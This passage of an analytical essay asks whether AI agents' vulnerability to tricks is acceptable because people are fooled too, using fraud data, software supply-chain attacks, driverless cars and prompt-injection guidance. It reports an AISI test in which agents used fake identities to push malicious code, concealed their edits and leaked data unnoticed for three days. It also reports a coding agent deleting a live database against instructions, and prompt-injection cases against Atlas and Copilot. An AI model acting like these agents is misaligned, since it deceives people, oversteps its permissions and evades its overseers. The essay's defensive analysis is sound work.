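Because 71% of the employees who sent a useful tip had received fraud training, ACFE also concluded that trained employees were more than twice as likely to send one. But 67% of the victim organizations trained their employees, so about that share of tipsters would have had training even if it made no difference.

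The figures on collusion suggest that checks work less well when they aren't independent. Frauds by one person had a median loss of $55,000, compared with $125,000 for two people and $324,000 for three or more. The median duration was 12 months in all three groups, so frauds involving more people took more each month. ACFE suggests that people who work together can get around controls more easily. For example, a second signature doesn't prevent fraud if the second signer is in on it. Losses may also rise with the number of people because some large frauds need more people to carry out.

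More than half of the victims (56%) recovered none of the lost money, and only 15% recovered all of it. Victims referred 54% of cases to law enforcement, and 72% of those referrals ended in a conviction.

### Harm that nobody reports

ACFE can count only the frauds that somebody found. Medicine gives a better idea of how much formal reporting misses, because reviewers can search patients' records for harm that staff never reported. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department reported that hospitals' incident reporting systems had captured only about 14% of the harmful events found among Medicare patients. In most of the other cases, staff had not considered the event reportable. Some of these events were unavoidable complications, so the figure doesn't exactly measure hidden errors, but it shows that a hospital can have a reporting system and still learn little from it.

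Aviation has tried to make it safer for people to report their own errors. American pilots can report their mistakes to NASA, which doesn't regulate them, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it promptly.

The fifth premise of the parity argument therefore needs some qualification for humans too. Institutions make exploitable people safer to rely on, but they often take a year to notice a fraud and can miss most of the harm that their reporting systems are meant to record.

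### Two attacks on open-source software

Volunteers maintain much of the software that companies depend on, and anyone can read its code and propose changes. Two attacks on such software show how human errors get caught when there are few formal checks.

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it unpaid. From 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan sent him useful improvements. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and urged him to share control. Collin, who had mentioned long-term mental health problems, gradually gave Jia Tan more authority, including the power to release new versions.

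In February and March 2024, two releases of the compression software XZ Utils contained a backdoor, hidden code that could let an attacker take control of a computer through SSH, a program for logging in remotely. Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024) explains that most of the malicious code was in compressed files disguised as test data. Part of the attack was missing from the public repository and appeared only in the downloadable packages, so somebody who read the repository would have seen nothing wrong.

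Andres Freund, a software engineer with no role in the XZ project, noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian Linux were using too much processing power and that a tool for finding memory errors was giving strange results. He first suspected that someone had tampered with Debian's copy of XZ. On 29 March 2024, he reported to a security mailing list that XZ itself contained a backdoor and that the person who had added the code was probably involved (*backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 2024). A few hours later, Ivan Delalande (2024) replied that he hoped a recent set of Linux kernel changes involving the same person would get extra scrutiny.

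The project's internal checks failed because the attacker had become one of the people who carried them out. Freund found the backdoor by measuring the behaviour of the finished program, which didn't require him to trust either maintainer. He was also lucky. If the backdoor had used less processing power, he might never have looked, and most stable versions of Linux would probably have adopted it within months.

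The second attack needed only one email. Josh Junon maintained several small packages on npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. In September 2025 he received a message that imitated npm and told him to update his two-factor authentication. He entered his details on a fake site, and the attacker used his account to publish malicious versions of packages that together had more than two billion downloads a week. The added code tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments to the attacker.

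Other people noticed almost at once, and most of the malicious versions were gone within a few hours. Junon quickly and publicly admitted what had happened, and the attacker seems to have stolen very little. The npm attack was much cruder than the XZ attack, and its code had visible effects as soon as it ran, which may explain why people caught it in hours instead of weeks.

In both cases a person fell for a trick and an outsider noticed the results, which supports the claim that communities can make up for exploitable experts. But neither project required a second, independent person to approve a release, and tricking one maintainer could affect a huge number of computers. Popular software, even when written entirely by people, shares this weakness with a fleet of identical AI agents.

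### A maintainer refuses an AI agent's code

In August 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that an AI agent had tried something similar to the XZ attack. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

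In the most serious case, an agent working on a security puzzle tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept the change. When somebody challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. A member of the public who was suspicious of a file from the agent opened it only in an isolated environment.

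In this case, people were the last safeguard against an AI attacker, and they stopped it. AISI found no evidence of real harm, but said that in several cases human vigilance had narrowly prevented it, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. One refusal is also little evidence of how often maintainers would refuse. The XZ attacker spent more than two years on one project, whereas the agent acted over about three days. An attacker with many agents could approach hundreds of maintainers at once and would need only one to agree.

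AISI's own controls did worse than the maintainer. The agents' activity began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the test as it ran, and staff noticed only on 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Within an hour of the alert, the institute had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. It then reviewed the full set of runs using automated searches and expert readers.

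The test conditions made such behaviour more likely. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the puzzle seem impossible to solve within the intended task. But the agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had what they needed to solve the puzzle properly.

### Checks available for AI agents

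Now suppose the email about the timber supplier's new bank account goes to an AI agent. Most of the human checks have some counterpart in 2026, but some counterparts are much more developed than others.

Spending limits transfer best to AI because they work whether or not the agent has been fooled. Under a system that OpenAI and the payments company Stripe announced in September 2025, a shopping agent receives a payment token that works only with one seller and up to a fixed amount. Schneier and Raghavan mention a story about a Taco Bell ordering system that crashed when a customer asked for 18,000 cups of water. A cap on quantities would have prevented that. A company running many copies of an agent also needs a limit on their combined spending, since 1,000 agents with a $20,000 limit each can still lose $20 million.

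The call back is harder to transfer to AI. A company can tell its agent to confirm new bank details using the number on file, but an email that can trick the agent into paying might also trick it into skipping the call. The payment software therefore has to enforce the rule by refusing to pay a new account until the confirmation arrives by a route the email's sender can't control.

Many AI agents ask a person to confirm important actions, but people stop paying attention when a system is usually right. Earlier research found this in experts as well as beginners, and training did little to prevent it, according to Ghanem's *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (July 2026), a paper about AI models that write, defend and test software. Ghanem predicts that when there are many actions to review, checking a sample carefully will catch more errors than asking someone to approve every one, but nobody has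 tested this directly for AI agents.

It also helps if a company can reverse an agent's actions. Ghanem describes a 2025 incident in which a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite instructions to change nothing. The company restored the data from a backup. The vendor then added safeguards that don't rely on the agent obeying instructions: it separated test data from live data, improved its tools for undoing changes, and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

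Companies can already be held liable for what their AI systems tell customers. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about discounted fares. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal rejected this. The ruling gives companies a reason to supervise their systems. However, while the threat of punishment may deter a dishonest clerk directly, with an AI agent it has to deter the people who deploy it.

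Public reporting of incidents is at an earlier stage. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state. It covers dangers such as deaths or a loss of control over a model, so it usually won't apply when an agent pays a forged invoice. AISI published its own report, but a company whose agent has been tricked may prefer to keep quiet. Among fraud victims that avoided law enforcement, 35% did so partly for fear of bad publicity.

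Disclosing flaws works fairly well when one company controls the system. In 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak a company's data without anyone clicking a link. They told Microsoft privately, and the company fixed the flaw on its own servers before they published the details. Schneier and Raghavan point out that such fixes block only particular techniques out of an endless supply.

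### Why a similar model is a weak reviewer

Because people are slow and lose concentration, a company may have another AI model give the second approval. But a group of copies of one model counts as only a few independent judges, as calculated earlier. Ghanem raises the same concern about a pair of models in which one does the work and the other checks it for mistakes.

Write b(x) for the chance that the first model makes a mistake on case x, and t(x) for the chance that the reviewer misses it. If the difficulty of the case is the only thing that connects their errors, the share of cases in which a mistake gets past both is

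average of b(x) × t(x) = (average of b) × (average of t) + covariance of b and t

The probability that two models both fail on a case is the product of their error rates plus the covariance of their failures. Testing the models separately and multiplying their error rates leaves out the covariance, which is positive when both tend to fail on the same cases and can easily be larger than the product.

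Suppose one forged invoice in ten is hard for both models to detect. The first model pays half of these, the reviewer misses half, and neither makes mistakes on other forgeries, so each handles 95% of forgeries correctly when tested separately. Together they let through 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of forgeries, ten times the 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% predicted by multiplying their error rates. The rate is higher because the reviewer catches 95% of all forgeries but only half of those the first model lets through.

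Ghanem proposes measuring this ratio, which is 10 in the example and would be 1 if errors were independent. But the measured ratio describes a typical mix of cases, and an attacker may send a different mix. If every forgery is of the hard kind, 25% get through, which is 100 times the original estimate.

Models trained on similar data are likely to share blind spots. A model that often writes a certain kind of insecure code does so because the code resembles its training data, so a similar model reviewing that code may not flag it. Prompt injection adds another risk, since a reviewing model that reads the same malicious email as the first model may follow the same hidden instruction.

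Ghanem hypothesizes that similar models would all fail together if they wrote, defended and tested the same software, and describes two related experiments from 2026. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had AI coding agents write 48 versions of one program, using 23 models. The versions often failed on the same inputs, especially where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Nogueira and colleagues found that combining five programs by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Neither experiment tested the full chain of writing, defending and testing software.

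People share blind spots too. In a 1980s experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had programmers independently write 27 versions of a program, and the versions failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance. So the objection to similar models is that a person's errors are likely to differ from a model's, as they do with pictures altered to fool image classifiers. This objection doesn't require people's errors to be independent of one another.

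That difference disappears if the person simply accepts what the model says. Ghanem cites an experiment by Perry and colleagues in which programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to think their code was secure. Reviewers might stay more independent if they had to record their own judgement before seeing the model's. In another experiment, this reduced over-reliance on AI.

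Using different models together also helps. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, taking the majority answer of three programs reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. Ordinary software with fixed rules is better still for anything a rule can cover. A program that compares the account number in an email with the one on file will give the same answer however urgent or friendly the email sounds. But if a fraudster has already changed the number on file, the program will approve the payment. Someone still has to decide what the rule should be and who may change the records.

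### What the checks cost in speed

Defenders of parity can reply that this all depends on building the right checks, and that companies took centuries to develop theirs for people. Software is even easier to check in some ways. A company can record everything an agent reads and does, then run it again on the same email to find out what went wrong. AISI could search all 122 of its runs, but there is no such record of what Lasse Collin was thinking when he gave Jia Tan control. Machines can also do some of the checking. Ghanem notes that in a US government competition in 2025, automated systems working without human help found 54 of 63 flaws the organisers had planted, along with 18 unknown ones in real software.

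This reply is largely right about what is possible, but it means the fifth premise is true only of companies that have built the checks. An agent with full access to a bank account and no payment limit doesn't become safer because such limits exist. Logs help only if they reach someone who will act on them in time. AISI recorded its agents' behaviour, but the record was no help for three days because nobody was looking at it.

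The main drawback is lost speed, which is often the reason for using agents. Schneier and Raghavan suggest that an agent can be any two of fast, smart and secure, but not all three. For a drive-through, they would choose fast and secure, with a system that handles only food orders and passes everything else to a manager.

The number of staff needed to confirm payments depends on how many payments a person has to check. The invented fleet of 1,000 agents handles 20,000 requests an hour. If confirming a request by telephone takes ten minutes, confirming all of them would occupy about 3,300 people. If only one request in 50 involves a new bank account, and the company confirms only those, it needs about 67 people. Handling all the requests without the agents would take 10,000 clerks, at two requests an hour each, so the company can make these calls and still save a great deal of labour.

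But this works only if the dangerous requests are easy to pick out and can wait. Software can easily recognise a new account number, but it can't easily recognise a forged invoice from a dishonest supplier with an existing account. Some decisions, such as whether to cut off a computer that is leaking data, can't wait ten minutes. Ghanem argues that a person should decide in advance which actions the agent may take at full speed, and should include only those that the company can undo soon enough. The agent can then disconnect the computer within a second, and somebody can reconnect it if that was a mistake.

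## What level of brittleness to tolerate

Checks cost money and slow an agent down, so a company has to decide how much failure to accept from it. Whether a fault is acceptable depends on how much harm it does, what it would cost to reduce, and who bears the loss. By the parity argument, the company should accept as much failure as we accept from people, but human failure shows only that a fault is common. Forged invoices fool clerks all over the world, and companies still use second signatures and audits to prevent them from being paid.

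We tolerate weakness in people because we can't redesign them, one person's mistake usually does little harm, and colleagues catch some of the serious mistakes. The resemblance between people and AI can justify tolerating brittleness in AI only to the extent that these reasons apply to AI too.

### Five possible standards

"As good as a human" could mean several things, and two other standards don't mention humans at all.

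1. **No worse than a typical person.** The system falls for tricks no more often than an ordinary person doing the same job. This is the standard that the parity argument most naturally supports. In *SusBench*, the agents roughly met it.
2. **No worse than a competent expert.** The comparison is with someone trained, sober and awake. Tseng and colleagues' human-robust criterion can be set at this level, but it concerns avoidable blunders, not how often they happen.
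3. **No worse than an expert inside a working institution.** This compares the agent and its safeguards with the expert and the colleagues, limits and audits around the expert.
4. **An exploit must cost more than it yields.** Tseng and colleagues measured the cost of an attack in computing power. This standard measures it in money and sets it against what the attacker gains.
5. **Losses must be bounded and recoverable.** Some attacks will succeed, and the people who bear the losses must be able to survive them and recover.

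FAR.AI's 2023 essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* contains a version of the fifth standard. That version allows attackers to gain 10% more in trades or temporarily divert most of a system's resources. But a diversion must do no permanent harm, and the attackers must eventually run out of such exploits, because otherwise an endless series of temporary losses could pass the test.

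The essay points out that perfect robustness is possible in narrow cases such as noughts and crosses, where a program can work through every line of play. For open-ended tasks, it suggests it may be enough for a system to detect exploitation and learn to resist it while in use, though an attacker could then try to corrupt what the system learns.

### One agent that pays invoices

Suppose the furniture maker from the earlier example lets an AI agent pay its invoices. The numbers that follow are invented. The firm receives 200 forged invoices a year, each for $5,000. A typical clerk would pay 4% of them, an experienced accountant 1%, and the agent 2%.

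The firm has two safeguards. Its banking software caps total payments to new accounts at $10,000 a day, and a bookkeeper reviews the week's payments every Friday. The review catches three quarters of the forgeries the agent pays, in time for the bank to recover the money, so 0.5% of all forgeries cost the firm money. If the accountant did the job, colleagues would also question odd invoices, and only 0.1% would cost the firm money.

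An attacker could also develop a forgery specifically for this agent. Suppose the attacker spends $80,000 practicing on a private copy and finds wording that fools the agent every time. The attacker could then take $10,000 a day until the Friday review, or at most $50,000, which is less than the practice cost and less than the $250,000 in losses the firm can absorb each year.

| Standard | Comparison | Result |
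|---|---|---|
| Typical person | Agent pays 2% of ordinary forgeries, clerk 4% | Pass |
| Competent expert | Agent pays 2%, accountant 1% | Fail |
| Expert inside an institution | 0.5% cost the firm money with the agent, 0.1% with the accountant | Fail |
| Exploit costs more than it yields | $80,000 to find, at most $50,000 from this firm | Pass, if no other firm uses the agent |
| Bounded and recoverable losses | At most $50,000 per exploit, $250,000 a year affordable | Pass, for up to five exploits a year |

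The agent fails the third standard, but the extra 0.4% of forgeries amounts to less than one a year and costs the firm an average of $4,000 a year. If the agent saves $60,000 a year in wages, the firm would be foolish to reject it for that failure alone.

The firm doesn't learn much from the agent passing the first standard either. Suppose the firm removes the $10,000 limit and the agent can reach an account holding $2 million. The agent still pays 2% of ordinary forgeries, so its results on the first three standards stay the same. But one tailored forgery could now empty the account, so the agent fails the last two standards badly. The human comparisons don't reflect this risk because they use the ordinary forgeries that people already receive. If attackers switch to the tailored forgery, the agent pays every one and fails the human comparisons too, unless someone finds an equally effective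 trick for accountants.

The firm can't apply the fourth standard by looking only at itself. If a second company uses the same agent with the same limits, the attacker can spend $80,000 and take $100,000 from the two. With 100 such companies, the exploit yields $5 million, although each company loses only $50,000. The standard also assumes that attackers want money, so it offers little protection against someone who only wants to ruin the firm.

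The fifth standard depends on how quickly attackers can find another exploit. Five successful exploits a year would use up everything the firm can afford to lose. One a week would cost $2.6 million a year, and the firm would fail even though it could survive any single attack. This is why FAR.AI requires that attackers eventually run out of exploits.

FAR.AI's thresholds would be too generous here, because they are meant for catastrophes. If the firm spends $4 million a year with its suppliers and they learn to trick the agent into overpaying by 10%, the firm loses $400,000 a year. A fraud that froze most of its cash for a month and then returned all of it might also pass FAR.AI's test, but the firm could miss its payroll. A company has to set its own threshold based on the losses it can afford.

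A vendor could also easily cheat with these standards by pointing out that 0.5% of forgeries cost the firm money with the agent, while an accountant pays 1% of them. Both figures are correct, but only the first includes the effect of the safeguards.

### What driverless cars are compared with

Driverless-car policy openly uses human benchmarks. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government said that regulators should license automated driving only if it promised to do less harm than human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". The German rule roughly compares cars with the average driver, whereas the British one compares them with a good driver. A car could be safer than the average driver but more dangerous than a sober, attentive one, because about three in ten US road deaths occur in crashes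 that involve a drunk driver.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports that over 127 million miles up to September 2025, its cars had 91% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than it would expect from human drivers in the same areas. It also reports 80% fewer crashes causing any injury. If these figures are even roughly right, keeping such cars off the road until they are perfect would lead to many avoidable injuries.

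Waymo did the analysis itself, and any such comparison has to estimate how many human crashes go unreported. The results apply to the cities and roads where Waymo operates, and may not hold in heavy snow. Deaths are also too rare to show much about whether Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers. At the US average of roughly 1.26 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about 1.6 deaths over this distance, so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have about a one in five chance of causing none. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

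Crash rates measure average-case performance, because roads contain plenty of careless people but very few who are trying to make a particular car fail. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco found that they could immobilise a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. A human driver would get out and remove the cone, so the trick clearly exploits a weakness that people don't have. It barely affects injury statistics, because a stopped car usually hurts nobody. The harm is usually small and easy to undo, unless the car is blocking an ambulance.

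Averages can also hide correlated failures. In December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in the road at about the same time. Waymo said its cars could handle a junction with no working lights, but sometimes sent remote staff requests for confirmation. The blackout produced so many requests that the staff fell behind.

A human benchmark is therefore more useful for driverless cars than for the invoice agent. A driverless car faces roughly the same hazards from month to month, so its past crashes are a reasonable guide to its future ones. The invoice agent's attackers will look for whatever it handles worst, so its record against last year's forgeries may be a poor guide to how it will do against new ones.

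### Official comparisons with scams

OpenAI has repeatedly compared prompt injection to tricks played on people. Its *Understanding prompt injections* classes it as a type of social engineering, which means manipulating someone into giving away information or access. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Atlas is a browser with an agent that can click and type for the user. In one demonstration, a user asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent follows instructions in a malicious email it finds in the inbox and sends the user's resignation to the chief executive.

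OpenAI infers from the comparison with scams that it must keep strengthening its defences and making attacks harder to carry out, which is close to the fourth standard. It trained a language model to invent attacks on the agent. The model can try an attack in a simulator, see how the agent would reason and act, and revise the attack several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the attacks that work.

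This is rehearsal by the defender. OpenAI's attacker also sees reasoning that the company hides from outsiders, so it may find exploits first. But in the post, OpenAI doesn't say how much harder attacks have become, and KataGo's developers found that training it against known attacks left it vulnerable to new ones. OpenAI says it wants people to trust the agent like a "highly competent, security-aware colleague or friend", which is the second standard and is more demanding than the comparison with scam victims might suggest.

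OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for limits on what an agent can do. It describes an attack reported by outside researchers, in which an email disguised as routine follow-up to a staff restructuring contained instructions for the recipient's AI assistant to submit an employee's details to an outside address. The attack worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says filters usually miss such messages because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context.

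OpenAI then compares the agent with a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so its software limits how much the worker can give away. OpenAI advises developers to build the controls that a person in the same job would work under. One control in ChatGPT detects when the assistant is about to send information from a conversation to a third party, and either asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer. This advice combines the third and fifth standards, since it uses an institution's safeguards and assumes some attacks will succeed.

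The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objects to the comparison with scams, arguing that people can learn to recognise scams, but prompt injection needs a technical fix that only OpenAI can supply. It reads OpenAI as shifting responsibility onto users, or at least suggesting that agents may fall for scams because people do.

The objection is right that a common fault isn't necessarily acceptable, but OpenAI doesn't claim otherwise in its posts, which describe a good deal of work to reduce the fault. The contrast with training people is also weaker than it sounds, because lessons barely reduced phishing failures at UC San Diego Health. The complaint about responsibility is stronger. In its 2025 post, OpenAI advises users to limit which accounts the agent can access, give it narrow instructions and check its requests for confirmation. The advice is sensible,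 but it leaves part of the defence to people who may not follow it.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), takes a different view. It compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which someone types a command in SQL, a database language, into a web form, for example, and the database carries it out. Developers can prevent this by passing the user's text to the database separately from the command, so that the text never counts as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it treats everything it reads as text from which to predict what comes next.

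David C, a technical director at the centre, calls language models "inherently confusable". He adds that a model doesn't understand a prompt as a person would, so a manipulated model isn't much like a deceived employee. Developers can reduce the risk but perhaps never eliminate it. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he says, a language model may be the wrong tool.

He recommends a simple rule, which he credits to an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model handles material from an outside party, its permissions should drop to that party's level. A supplier can send the furniture maker an invoice but can't pay itself, so an agent reading the supplier's email shouldn't be able to pay the supplier either. A separate part of the system would have to make the payment, using details the supplier can't alter.

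In 2026 the centre and agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada and New Zealand issued joint guidance, published by ASD's ACSC, the Australian government's cyber security centre. The agencies warn that governance designed for people doesn't always work for AI agents. They describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, then approves payments through the agent without setting off any alerts. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent made the payments.

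The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. Followed strictly, this advice might rule out the furniture maker's agent unless a person approved its payments. They suggest having several agents approve decisions with moderate stakes, but this adds little protection if the agents share weaknesses.

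The British centre issued further interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took unauthorised actions. It recommended restricted environments, human oversight and tight access control, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The news site DIGIT quotes the centre as saying that an agent isn't ready if an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain what it does.

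OpenAI and David C disagree about whether prompt injection resembles deceiving a person, but they give much of the same practical advice. Both expect some attacks to succeed and want to limit the damage, so the case for such limits doesn't depend on the comparison with people. They differ more on jobs where even limited damage would be too much. David C says the answer may be not to use a language model for these jobs, and comparisons with human weakness give no reason to reject that answer.

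### The charge of a double standard

Some philosophers think we demand too much of machines because we overrate people. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) make this argument about transparency, or how well anyone can see why a decision was made, in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*. People can't explain the inner workings of their own decisions, though critics fault neural networks for the same opacity. A lender may turn down a scruffy applicant on a hunch and then sincerely give a respectable reason.

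Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but they object to demanding a kind of explanation that no human decision-maker has ever given. We accept a judge's stated reasons without asking for a description of the judge's brain, and they think we should generally want similar reasons from a machine.

They argue that AI is about as transparent as people, so asking it to be more transparent is a mistake. The parity argument has almost the same structure, but it is about exploitability rather than transparency.

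Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the step from the first half to the second. He argues that even if people and machines are equally opaque, the hidden processes may be more dangerous in machines. An algorithm may discriminate in ways that are newer and harder to detect than those of a prejudiced official. Hill also imagines new kinds of human who developed as quickly as AI, in equally varied conditions, and who might care as little about other people. He thinks we shouldn't entrust our decisions to them either. He applies the same rule to people and machines, and the result is stricter for machines only because they differ from people in ways that matter.

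The same reply works for exploitability. If an agent works ten times as fast as a clerk, and each successful fraud costs the same and takes equally long to correct, the agent needs a tenth of the clerk's error rate to stay within the same limit on losses. Nobody calls it a double standard when companies check a treasurer who can move $2 million more closely than an assistant who looks after the petty cash.

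Similarity often makes exploits more dangerous, so one part of Hill's case applies less well to them. He thinks human opacity is safer partly because it is stable and much the same in everyone, while AI systems are diverse and change quickly. AI systems also share more mistakes than he suggests.

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, defend a stricter standard for a different reason. They argue that people bear more responsibility for what an algorithm does than for what another person decides, because people design algorithms and can change them. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed on Lion Air Flight 610, killing 189 people. The plane's automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor, and when that sensor sent a false reading, the system pushed the nose down. A more robust design could have prevented that. Günther and Kasirzadeh treat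 the stricter standard as a default that might give way if it kept people from using a very useful algorithm.

This argument assumes that developers have more control over a model than they sometimes do, as the repeated attempts to repair KataGo show. They have much more control over what surrounds the model, such as spending limits and access to accounts, and the Boeing example is really about this kind of design. We can therefore hold a company fully responsible for giving an agent unlimited access to the company's bank account, even if nobody knows how to build an agent that can't be fooled.

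People who demand that AI never be fooled do hold it to a double standard. The furniture maker's agent pays half as many ordinary forgeries as a typical clerk, and the $10,000 limit caps the loss from a tailored one. If the firm rejected the agent only because someone could trick it, and gave the job to a clerk with no limit, it would probably lose more money.
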